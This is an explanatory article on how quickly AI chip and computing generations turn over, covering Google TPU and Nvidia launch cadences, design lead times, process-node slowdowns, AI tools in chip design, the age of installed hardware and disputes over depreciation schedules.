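# How fast hardware and software generations turn over in computing, and the effect on research cycles

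## What counts as a generation in computing, and how is turnover measured?

Computers usually go out of date before they wear out. Chip makers release faster processors, software companies update their programs, artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories release new models, and most users eventually switch. A generation here is a version of a chip, program, model or method that replaces its predecessor for the same use. The speed of turnover matters to research because so much of it depends on computers. A group's hardware limits how large a calculation it can run, and in AI, researchers study the programs and models as well as using them as tools.

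Turnover can be measured in several ways, even for a single product. A company may launch a new chip every year, spend three years designing each one, and sell them to customers who use them for five years. None of these intervals determines the others, though people often quote one when they mean another.

### The quantities, in one family of chips

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are chips for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI models. Google began using the first generation in 2015 and announced the eighth in April 2026. It had announced the seventh, Ironwood, at the same event a year earlier, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. The cadence of TPUs, the interval between launches of successive generations, is therefore now about one year.

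Lead time runs from the start of work on a generation to its launch, and for TPUs it is longer than the cadence. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said on the Latent Space podcast in February 2026 that a design started today might take two years to reach a data centre. Service life runs from launch until nobody uses the generation for a stated purpose, and Dean put it at three to five years. The purpose has to be stated because a chip that is too slow to train the largest models can still be good enough to answer users' questions. By Dean's reckoning, a TPU designer therefore has to guess what people will want to compute two to six years ahead.

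The installed base is all the units of every generation in use at a given time, and it can differ greatly from the newest product. In mid-November 2026, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, listed both Ironwood and the sixth generation, Trillium, as available and marked the whole eighth generation as "coming soon". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide so far are equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a chip launched in late 2022. Because this estimate counts sales, it overstates the installed base by the chips that owners have since scrapped.

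Current sales, by contrast, overstate how quickly the chips in use turn over. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But the older chips remained in use. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so a chip stays in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Academic use lags further. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counted 15,327 citations in research papers of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, against 902 for the whole Blackwell family, which is two generations newer.

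Feedback delay is the time between doing something and being able to use what is learned from the result. For a chip designer, it is the time between shipping a chip and shipping a later one that uses lessons from it. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Patterson, 2021) describes what Google learned from TPUs in use since 2015. The lessons included designing for the total cost of owning a chip instead of its initial cost, and letting several users share one. Google applied them to the TPUv4i, deployed in 2020. The delay was therefore at most five years, and shorter for lessons that came from chips after the first.

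Two more terms belong to AI in particular. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The computation adjusts them over and over so that the model's errors on its training data shrink. For large models a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and at that scale a one-point loss in productive time can cost days, as Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, points out. (Amin Vahdat is Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure.)

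Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of model performance. If a model of a given quality took 100 units of computation last year and takes 50 this year, algorithmic progress was a factor of two, even on the same chips. Longterm Wiki's *Compute & Hardware*, as of February 2026, reports that efficiency doubles every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen.

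### From cadence to pace

A cadence gives no speed of improvement until somebody adds the gain per generation, the factor by which a generation improves on its predecessor on a stated measure. Suppose each generation improves on the last by a factor g and a new one arrives every T years. After n years there have been n/T generations, and their gains multiply, so the total improvement is g^(n/T). Setting n to one gives the pace:

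yearly factor = g^(1/T)

A chip line that launches every two years and doubles in performance each time improves by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, per year. A line that launches every year and improves 1.41-fold each time has twice as many launches but the same rate of improvement.

Halving the time between generations therefore speeds progress only if the gain per generation stays above the square root of the old gain. In the example, the threshold is 1.41. Yearly gains of 1.6-fold would compound to 2.56-fold over two years, beating the old twofold gain, but yearly gains of 1.3-fold would compound to only 1.69-fold. Launch dates alone can't show whether shorter cycles came with smaller gains.

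The same formula converts doubling times to annual growth factors. Doubling every eight months means g = 2 and T = 2/3, which gives a factor of 2.8 per year, and the range of five to fourteen months gives factors from 5.3 down to 1.8. The result depends strongly on T. ITPro reports that the TPU 8t, the eighth-generation training chip, is about 2.8 times as powerful as Ironwood. Over one year, that is a factor of 2.8, but if the real interval between usable products turned out to be eighteen months, the annual factor would be 2.0.

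The gain g is no easier to define, because it depends on what is measured. In the keynote transcribed as Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave several figures for the company's Vera Rubin system. Compared with the previous system, a rack has 1.7 times the transistors, 3.5 times the peak speed in training and 5 times the peak speed in inference, which means running a finished model. It also draws twice the power, so the gains per unit of electricity, which would matter to a laboratory short of power, are 1.75 in training and 2.5 in inference.

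The choice of predecessor matters as much. Google advertises Trillium as 4.7 times faster at peak than the TPU v5e, which was the economical one of two fifth-generation chips. Google's developer site lists peak speeds of 918 trillion operations per second for Trillium, 197 for the v5e and 459 for the larger v5p, so Trillium is exactly twice as fast as the v5p.

### Overlapping development

A company has to work on several generations at once if developing each one takes longer than the gap between launches. Nvidia now launches data-centre chips about once a year, but it said in January 2026 that it had begun developing Rubin three years earlier, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 'Revolutionary' Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*. PC Gamer's *Move over Blackwell* reports that when a journalist asks about the product on sale, senior chip engineers sometimes have to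 think back years, since they are probably already working on the one after next.

Suppose a company launches a chip every January and takes three years to develop each one. Early in 2027 it has three designs in progress: the 2028 chip, begun in January 2025; the 2029 chip, begun in January 2026; and the 2030 chip, just begun. The 2027 chip then reaches customers and turns out to have too little memory. The 2028 design is nearly finished and the 2029 design is well along. If the company notices the problem within weeks, the 2030 chip is the first it can design from the start to fix it, and that chip launches three years after the flawed one. If the company doesn't notice until the summer, the first such chip is the one it begins in January 2028 and launches in 2031.

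If the same company had launched only every two years, with the same three-year lead time, a lesson learned at a random moment would have taken an average of four years to reach a launched product. The next design would have begun a year later on average, and its launch would have followed three years after that. With yearly launches, the average wait for a new design is six months, so the total is three and a half years. Doubling the number of launches therefore cuts the feedback delay by an eighth. Even more frequent launches could not reduce it below the three-year lead time.

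Dean's account of the TPU fits this arithmetic. Because design takes two years and a chip launches each year, big changes prompted by current research go into "TPU N plus two", where N is today's chip, though small ones can sometimes make it into N plus one. His planning horizon doesn't seem to have shrunk much. He was already discussing hardware design over a five-year window in 2018, according to *Google AI Chief Jeff Dean's ML System Architecture Blueprint* (2018). Over roughly the same period, the time between launches fell from two years to one. Google's developer site dates the second TPU generation to 2017 and the fourth to 2021. The comparison is rough, since a planning window is not a measured delay, but it is what we would expect if launches became more frequent while design still took as long.

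When chip designers can't wait for evidence, they bet on features that may not prove useful. Dean described giving a small part of the chip to a speculative feature that might make some operation ten times faster. If the feature fails, little is lost. Designers run more experiments before making bigger bets. Google's researchers also shape their models to suit the chips they know are coming. Vahdat attributes the decision to split the eighth generation into separate chips for training and inference partly to a demand forecast Google made "several years ago".

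When generations overlap, trouble with one need not delay the next. A design flaw delayed Nvidia's Blackwell chips and forced the company to redesign them, but work on the two products that followed was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia confirms Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin GPUs are on track*. Overlap also requires a large staff. Nvidia estimated that Vera Rubin took 15,000 engineer-years from the start of design to the first working rack. A company that launched a generation of that size every year would need about 15,000 engineers permanently, whether each design took two years or four. Launching every second year would require half as many.

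### Names, dates and revisions

Measuring turnover requires deciding which products to count and when each one began, and companies' own labels are a poor guide to both. Nvidia's Rubin racks have 72 sockets for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip it sells for AI, the same number as its Blackwell racks. Each socket holds two pieces of silicon, and for a while Nvidia counted those instead and called the Rubin rack NVL144, which wrongly suggested that the number of GPUs had doubled. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* says the company confused itself and quite a few customers. Nvidia later went back to the name NVL72.

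Launch dates are worse, because a modern chip has so many. Nvidia put Rubin on its public roadmap in June 2024. In January 2026 Huang said it was in "full production", meaning then that the chips were back from the manufacturers and customers could expect to deploy them in the second half of the year, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026) reported. Early in the year Nvidia shipped samples for customers to begin testing, according to Williams, in *Nvidia Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp*. In June Nvidia announced full production again, with production shipments to start in the autumn. It did not report that the system had shipped until November, in its results for the quarter to 25 October. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Vera Rubin revenue for that quarter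 at $20 billion, so Nvidia was already shipping in volume.

The January declaration and the end of that quarter are more than nine months apart, most of a yearly cycle. If the gap is the same for every generation, it cancels when one date is subtracted from the next. But dating one generation by its shipments and the next by a keynote speech distorts the measured interval between them. Epoch AI avoids this by tracking sales. Sales of Hopper, the H100's generation, took off in 2023 after a late 2022 launch, and Blackwell's took off in early to mid-2025.

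Measured turnover also depends on whether revisions count as generations. Blackwell Ultra, which Tom's Hardware calls a "mid-cycle refresh", came between Blackwell and Rubin. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Gears Up for Next-Gen Vera Rubin AI Servers*, credited Nvidia with a product cycle of six to eight months when Blackwell Ultra was barely in production. The step from Blackwell to Rubin took around a year and a half, measured by volume sales and not counting the refresh.

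Either way of counting can give a sensible pace, provided the gain and the interval belong to the same pair of chips. The Next Platform lists Rubin at 50 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) at four-bit precision, the original Blackwell B200 at 10 and the Ultra version, the B300, at 15. From the B200 to Rubin, performance rose fivefold in a year and a half, or by a factor of 2.9 per year. From the B300 to Rubin, it rose 3.3-fold in about a year, or by a factor of about 3.3 per year. Combining the fivefold gain with the one-year interval wrongly gives a factor of 5 per year.

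One generation number can also cover several products. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced Google's latest additions to its eighth generation, bringing the total to four systems in a single year. The 8i Max puts two chips on one package, and the 8tx replaces the Arm processors that manage the TPUs with AMD ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. The four systems count as one generation because Google sells them side by side for different jobs, and none replaces another for the same use. Counting them separately would imply a new generation every three months on average.

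## How fast do chip generations turn over?

The best-known growth rate in computing comes from Gordon Moore, who was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor in 1965. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, published that year, he noted that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had roughly doubled every year. He guessed that it would keep doing so for a decade, reaching about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, revised the forecast to a doubling every two years from about 1980, which cuts the yearly growth factor from 2 to 1.41.

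Chips had gained components because they had grown larger, their features had become finer, and designers had learned to waste less space. Moore made the revision because he thought there was little wasted space left to eliminate.

### Process generations

Moore's law describes how long the number of transistors on a chip takes to double, and it became a schedule when manufacturers planned around it. A process is the set of manufacturing steps that turns a silicon wafer into chips. Each new process traditionally fitted about twice as many transistors into the same area. In the 1990s, the industry moved from introducing a new process every three years to every two, which was fast enough to keep pace with Moore's law.

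From 2006, Intel followed a schedule it called "tick-tock". One year it moved an existing design to a new manufacturing process, and the next year it introduced a new design on the same process. If a chip failed, engineers had only one new thing to check. Customers got a new product about once a year, although each process and each basic design lasted about two years.

The first processors on Intel's 65-nanometre process went on sale in January 2006. The next four processes followed at intervals of 22, 26, 27 and 29 months, so generations were already lengthening before the delay at 10 nanometres. Apart from a token shipment in 2018, laptops with 10-nanometre chips did not arrive until September 2019, five years after the first 14-nanometre ones. In early 2016, Intel had dropped tick-tock, its two-step cycle of a new process followed by a new chip design, and added a third step, a further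 refinement of the same process.

Intel had planned an unusually large step to 10 nanometres, with 2.7 times as many transistors per unit of area. Over five years, that gain is a factor of 1.22 per year. Intel attempted this step without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns, so it had to expose some layers several times. The delay also held up new processor cores, because Intel had designed them for the 10-nanometre process and could not easily move them back to the older one. It therefore sold desktop chips based on the 2015 core until 2021.

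TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most leading AI chips, has avoided a failure of that kind, but the intervals between its generations have lengthened too. It began volume production at 7 nanometres in April 2018, at 5 in the spring of 2020, at 3 in late December 2022 and at 2 in the final quarter of 2025. These figures are product names and no longer correspond to any physical dimension on the chip. The gaps between generations are roughly 24, 32 and 36 months.

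The gains have also shrunk. TSMC advertised about 1.8 times the logic density for the first of these steps and 1.6 to 1.7 times for the second. For the third it advertised at least 1.15 times, but that figure is for a typical chip, including memory cells, which now barely shrink. AI chips moved to yearly launches while new manufacturing processes were arriving more slowly and bringing smaller gains.

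### Nvidia's yearly launches

In June 2024, Huang said that Nvidia would upgrade its AI accelerators every year, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026 (King and Savov, 2024, *Nvidia says next-gen AI platform Rubin to come in 2026*). The Next Platform first saw signs of this plan in an October 2023 roadmap in a financial presentation.

Production shipments are the best test of whether Nvidia has kept to its plan. The first Hopper systems shipped in the autumn of 2022, and Blackwell followed in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Blackwell Ultra production units began shipping two quarters later, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Huang Bets Full Stack Beats Open Source*. VectorShift reports that by the next quarter, Ultra made up about two-thirds of Blackwell revenue.

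Rubin is harder to date, so the table gives a range. Quartr's *NVIDIA (NVDA) Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026) puts Rubin's first production shipments in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) described the platform in its results for that quarter as still "ramping into full production", with racks running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud and other partners.

| Product | First production shipments | Time since the previous row |
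|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | August–October 2022 | |
| Blackwell | November 2024–January 2025 | 27 months |
| Blackwell Ultra | May–July 2025 | 6 months |
| Vera Rubin | May–October 2026 | 12–15 months |
| Rubin Ultra | planned for 2027 | |
| Feynman | planned for 2028 | |

Nvidia's "yearly" cadence looks a lot like tick-tock: it releases a new architecture, then a revision of it, then another new architecture. The interval between new architectures fell from 27 months between Hopper and Blackwell to between 18 and 21 months between Blackwell and Rubin, a reduction of roughly a quarter or a third rather than a half. A Feynman launch in the second half of 2028 would bring the interval back to about two years. Nvidia had also revised Hopper, with the H200 in 2024, before the yearly plan had produced anything.

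### The Kyber rack

Nvidia now sells whole racks, and a rack can be late even when its chip is on schedule. The original plan for 2027 was to change both at once. In March 2025 Huang announced a rack called Kyber for the second half of 2027. It would draw about 600 kilowatts and hold Rubin Ultra packages with four large GPU dies each, according to Data Center Dynamics. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package holds one or more.) When Huang showed the boards a year later, covers hid the GPU slots, and heise online's *Kyber Rack* presumed that no finished samples existed yet.

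In July 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia's Kyber rack had been delayed by more than twelve months, to 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to the rack's design, which doubles the number of GPU packages from 72 to 144 and replaces the cables between them with one rigid circuit board that carries every link between GPUs. Trade analyses describe this board as 78 layers thick and nearly a square metre in area, with wires no more than 25 micrometres apart. The same connections would take over 20,000 cables. SemiAnalysis also wrote that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap of two existing racks bolted back to back because its largest customers did not want to run them.

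Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware pointed out that this could mean the original roadmap or one that Nvidia had already changed. *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) treats the statement as a denial of the delay. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites suppliers in Taiwan who said the rack's troubles were unlikely to alter the chip roadmap. Ten days after the SemiAnalysis posts, Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the Kyber date, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). Rubin's schedule was not in doubt because it uses the existing rack.

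By November 2026 Huang had resigned, and Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told investors that the roadmap was on track. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the roadmap has Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. These dates are for chip platforms, so Nvidia could ship Rubin Ultra in the older racks in 2027, deliver Kyber in 2028, and still describe its roadmap as on track. Kress's statement therefore doesn't refute the reported delay.

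Just before the Kyber news, Nvidia also reportedly replaced the four-die Rubin Ultra with a two-die version because of concerns about manufacturing. That would halve each package's planned computing power from 100 petaflops at four-bit precision to 50, the same as the ordinary Rubin. If the report is right, Nvidia may launch Rubin Ultra on time in 2027 with almost no gain over Rubin in peak arithmetic per package. Any improvement would have to come from elsewhere, such as memory or price.

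### Other makers

Nvidia's rivals have converged on about a year as well, though most of them have done it only once or twice.

Google made Trillium generally available in December 2024 and Ironwood about eleven months later. The eighth generation was still unavailable in mid-November 2026, so the gap after Ironwood will be at least a year. Amazon opened its first Trainium chip to cloud customers in October 2022, Trainium2 in December 2024 and Trainium3 in December 2025, at intervals of 26 and 12 months.

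AMD launched the MI300X in December 2023, two years after the MI250X. In June 2024, at the same trade show as Nvidia, it promised yearly Instinct launches. It then shipped the MI325X, which had the same design with more memory, and followed it with a new architecture, the MI350 series, in June 2025. The two architectures launched 18 months apart, as Nvidia's did.

Meta has the most aggressive schedule, though most of it is still a plan. It presented its first two MTIA chips, which it designs for its own services, in May 2023 and April 2024. In March 2026 it set out a schedule for four more, the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, over about two years. Meta can plan for intervals of around six months because it builds these chips from smaller dies that it can replace separately, and because several of the chips fit the same racks. Kyber shows the risk of changing the rack instead. The shorter the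 interval, though, the less Meta can change in each generation.

### Where the lead time goes

A large AI chip goes through many stages. The durations below are typical, and the design stages overlap a good deal.

Architects spend six months to a year deciding how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip needs, and how its parts should communicate. They test proposals on software models of the chip. The hard part is guessing what customers will run several years later, and faster models help only a little with that.

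Logic designers then write the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, while a verification team, often larger, looks for errors in it. Together these jobs commonly take a year to eighteen months. Verification determines the schedule because nobody can test every state of a chip with billions of transistors, and a simulated chip runs many thousands of times slower than a real one. The teams stop when they judge that the rate of new bugs is low enough to accept the risk, and they often judge wrongly. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only 14% of custom-chip projects had a first version good enough for production, and three-quarters ran late.

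Layout, which turns the logic into shapes on silicon, takes another six to twelve months and partly overlaps with verification. Engineers place the blocks, route the wires between them and check that every signal arrives in time. If one doesn't, they adjust the layout and check again, and sometimes they have to ask the logic designers to change the logic.

Physical limits then determine how long manufacturing takes. The US Semiconductor Industry Association puts fabrication on advanced processes at 14 to 20 weeks, and assembly, packaging and testing at about six more. The manufacturer builds a chip layer by layer, and must finish each layer before starting the next. As a rule of thumb, each patterned layer takes a day to a day and a half, and leading processes have around 80. A second factory would produce more wafers but wouldn't finish any single wafer sooner. A customer can pay to skip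 the queues between machines, but this doesn't shorten the processing itself.

Packaging is now a separate source of risk, because an AI chip combines several dies with stacks of memory. The flaw that delayed Blackwell was mild. The design worked, but too few chips on each wafer were usable, and Nvidia had to change one of the masks that carry the pattern. Engineers plan for such repairs by holding some wafers back before the wiring layers are added. If the fault is only in the wiring, they can finish those wafers with a corrected pattern and save weeks. If it is in the transistors underneath, they have to start again, which takes another four or five months.

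Rack integration comes last, and Nvidia has made clear progress on it. It designed the Rubin rack's trays without cables, which NVIDIA (2026) says makes assembly and servicing up to 18 times faster than with Blackwell. The large cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell had taken, according to Kerravala. But customers first need a building with enough power and cooling. Miami Herald's *Nvidia's Rubin reassurance protects a much bigger AI bet* likewise treats production and mass deployment as separate events.

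Rubin's dates fit this outline. Development began around the start of 2023. In August 2025, NVIDIA said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the platform's chips were "in fab". Production shipments began about a year later. Rubin therefore spent about two and a half years in design and one year in fabrication, testing, correction and integration. Halving the design time would have cut the lead time from about three and a half years to a little over two, and eliminating it would still have left a year.

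### What AI tools have shortened

Nearly all the published successes of AI in chip design are in layout and logic design. The most famous, and most disputed, is a neural network that Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021). The network, later named AlphaChip, decides where a chip's large blocks should go. It places them one at a time and then receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. After training on earlier chips, it produced layouts for new ones in under six hours. According to the paper, these were as good as or better than layouts that had taken human experts months. Google later reported using AlphaChip in three TPU generations, for 10 blocks in the first and 25 in the third, where its wires were about 6% shorter than those in the human layouts.

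Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt Google's method. Their 2023 paper, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique of random rearrangement, generally did better. In 2024, Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, argued that the original comparisons were unsound and that Google had not released enough data for anyone to check them.

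Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), argued that the San Diego group had not first trained the method on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. The first objection is serious because learning from earlier chips is the method's main idea. But Google's use of AlphaChip in real products shows only that it is good enough to use. It is still unclear whether AlphaChip beats the best alternative given the same time and computing power, and a fair test on a modern chip would need designs that companies keep secret.

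The dispute has limited bearing on turnover, because block placement is only one step within layout. If AlphaChip saved months on that step for every TPU, the saving has been hard for outsiders to detect, since in 2026 Dean still put the time from design to data centre at about two years.

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has given a similar example. When Nvidia moves to a new process, it has to redraw a library of a few thousand small standard circuits. This used to take eight engineers about ten months, and a program now does it overnight on one GPU. That saves about 80 months of labour per process, but it shortens the lead time only if the rest of the project was waiting for the library.

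Agents that write whole designs arrived in 2026. The start-up Verkor gave its system, Design Conductor, a specification of a couple of hundred words for a simple processor. Twelve hours later, the system had produced a complete layout that ran at about 1.5 gigahertz in simulation, using an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Verkor did not have the chip manufactured. The processor used RISC-V, an open instruction set with a freely available reference simulator, so the agent could check its work against known correct behaviour at every step. The designers of a new AI accelerator have no such reference until they write one, and much of verification is finding errors in the specification itself. Still, doing in twelve hours what would take a small team months is a large change, and I expect it to matter most next in verification.

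### Did yearly launches raise the pace?

The speedup from one chip generation to the next depends on whether it is measured in 4-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. The table compares Nvidia's successive architectures at 16-bit precision, which all of them support, using the peak matrix multiplication speeds in the company's specifications.

| Step | Years between first shipments | Transistors per package | 16-bit speed | Speed per transistor | 16-bit gain per year |
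|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | about 3 | 2.6× | 2.5× | 1.0× | 1.4× |
| A100 to H100 | 2.4 | 1.5× | 3.2× | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| H100 to Blackwell | 2.25 | 2.6× | 2.5× | 1.0× | 1.5× |
| Blackwell to Rubin | 1.5–1.75 | 1.6× | 1.6× | 1.0× | 1.3–1.4× |

On this measure, the pace has not risen. The interval before Rubin was the shortest of the four, but the gain was the smallest, and the yearly improvement factor was no higher than in 2017–2020. Only the H100 did much more work per transistor than its predecessor. In the other three steps, speed grew about as fast as the number of transistors.

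Nvidia added those transistors in different ways. Blackwell uses a version of the same TSMC process as Hopper, so most of its increase came from putting two dies in a package instead of one. Each die was already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. Using two dies is a new form of Moore's first source of growth, larger chips, and the buyer pays for the extra silicon. Rubin kept two dies and gained its extra transistors from TSMC's 3-nanometre process. New processes now arrive about three years apart, so Nvidia can't move to one every year, which helps explain why it planned four dies for Rubin Ultra.

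Rubin's fivefold gain over Blackwell at four-bit precision makes for a much faster pace, but transistors account for only a factor of 1.6. The remaining factor of about 3.1 comes from doing more four-bit arithmetic per transistor. Part of that, a factor of about 1.4, applies only to inference, where Rubin compresses data as it computes. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so halving their length can roughly double the speed. But a four-bit number has only sixteen possible values, which leaves little room to shorten numbers further.

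Price-performance, the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, follows a similar pattern to the 16-bit figures. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that it improves about 1.35-fold per year. At that rate, a generation that arrives after two years should offer 1.82 times as much per dollar, and one that arrives after a year only 1.35 times. Adding dies to a package raises its speed much more than its price-performance, because it also raises the cost. Because the estimate is a trend fitted over many years, a change since 2024 would take time to show up in it.

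Nvidia's own figures are far higher. It advertises that Rubin, compared with Blackwell, has up to ten times lower cost per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and needs a quarter as many GPUs to train a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model activates only some of its parameters for each token and spreads them over many chips, so it gains a lot from Rubin's links between GPUs, which have twice the bandwidth of Blackwell's. Nvidia's figures are a seller's best cases, but a laboratory that trains large models of this type at low precision has probably seen faster progress than 1.35-fold per year.

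Blackwell Ultra has the same number of transistors as Blackwell and reaches 1.5 times its four-bit speed, partly because Nvidia removed most of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. Peak 64-bit speed fell from about 40 trillion operations per second to just over one trillion. Many physics and climate simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, so researchers in those fields may have seen no improvement.

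## How long does old hardware stay in use?

When Nvidia launches a new chip, owners keep running their old ones, often on work less demanding than training the largest AI models.

### Training the largest models

Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in use for training frontier models, which it defined as models among the ten largest by training computation when published. A design's frontier lifespan runs from its release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. Excluding consumer graphics cards, Epoch found 14 designs used to train at least one frontier model.

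Some of those designs may still be used to train more frontier models, so their lifespans aren't complete. Epoch therefore excluded any design used to train a frontier model published in the previous seven months. It chose seven months because, in its data on the V100 (Nvidia's 2017 chip) and later designs, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design were no longer than that.

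Of the twelve remaining designs, the five that date from the V100 onwards had a median lifespan of 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5), and the seven older ones had a median of 2.6 years (range 0.6 to 3.7). Nvidia was then releasing a new architecture every two to three years, so a chip that lasted 3.9 years was still used to train frontier models for about a year or more after its successor shipped. If launches come every year, a chip with the same lifespan would still be in use after three successors had shipped.

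The increase from 2.6 to 3.9 years may partly reflect the newer chips' popularity. A chip's lifespan ends when the last model is trained on it, so a chip that trains many models has more chances of a late one. The newer designs trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 for the older ones. When Epoch repeated the analysis on its wider set of "notable" models, which brings in less popular chips, the median for designs since the V100 fell to 2.1 years, and individual lifespans ranged from 0.3 to 6.5 years.

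With only five designs, the median is the third-longest lifespan, and one more design could shift it by months. The seven-month rule also excludes any old design still in use, so the longest lifespans are the most likely to be missing. Publication delays slightly inflate the estimate, because developers publish models weeks or months after training ends. Epoch could not identify the chips behind 24 of 88 frontier models, though it judged that only nine of these could affect the result. (Elsewhere in the same analysis, Epoch gives the number of frontier models as 149.) More generally, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, found no public record of the training chips for over 40% of the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. About four years is a reasonable rough estimate for a popular design,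 but the data can't support a more precise one.

Most chips never train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together.

### A young installed base

The world's AI chips are young on average, almost entirely because the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown so quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that this quarterly total had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull between generations, since Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by July.

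Suppose sales grow by a factor g every year and owners never retire anything. Total capacity a years ago was then g^(−a) of today's total, and everything else has arrived since:

share of capacity less than a years old = 1 − g^(−a)

If total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and no hardware is retired, 60% of that capacity is less than a year old. Its median age equals the time capacity takes to double, about nine months.

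| Yearly growth in sales | Under one year old | Median age | Over five years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 60% | 9 months | 1% |
| 1.5× | 33% | 21 months | 13% |
| 1.2× | 17% | 46 months | 40% |

The formula assumes that growth has always been steady, which it hasn't. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year, so 62% of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old, regardless of how fast it grew before.

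At this rate of growth, retiring old chips has little effect on total capacity or its age mix. If owners scrapped every chip at three years old, capacity would fall by only 6%, and the share under a year old would rise from 60% to 64%. Epoch AI also expects retirement to have little effect on its totals. A median age of nine months is compatible with chips lasting either three years or ten, so we can't infer their lifespan from it.

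A chip generation's share of computing power can fall even when its total computing power does not. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia AI chips at the end of 2022 to 21% at the end of 2024. Ampere's total computing power was slightly higher at the end of 2024 than two years earlier, but its share fell because Hopper chips had added much more.

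Single laboratories can have even younger fleets. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. By then, OpenAI had therefore been using at least two-thirds of its capacity for less than a year.

Installed hardware looks older when measured by number of chips than by computing power, because older chips are slower. If each year's chips are 1.5 times as fast as the previous year's, computing power can grow 2.5-fold a year while the number of chips grows only 1.67-fold. In that case, 40% of chips are less than a year old and the median age is 16 months.

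### Three years or six?

How long chips last has become a financial dispute because of depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads a machine's cost over its expected life. A $40,000 chip adds $6,667 a year to expenses if it is expected to last six years and $13,333 if it is expected to last three, so assuming a longer life raises current reported profit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the depreciation schedules of these five companies cover most AI hardware.

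Hyperscalers used to depreciate servers over three or four years and now mostly use five or six (Cooper, 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). In early 2025, Amazon cut the depreciation period for some equipment from six years to five, citing the "increased pace of technology development", and took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it retired early. Around the same time, Meta extended the period for most of its servers from four to five years to five and a half. That reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs.

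Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the 2008 housing collapse, argues that the real replacement cycle is two to three years. The National Law Review reports his estimate that the longer depreciation schedules will overstate the big cloud companies' earnings by more than $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2026) describes a similar argument by Brightman, who counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and a share of the purchase price. He estimates that this happens at about three years.

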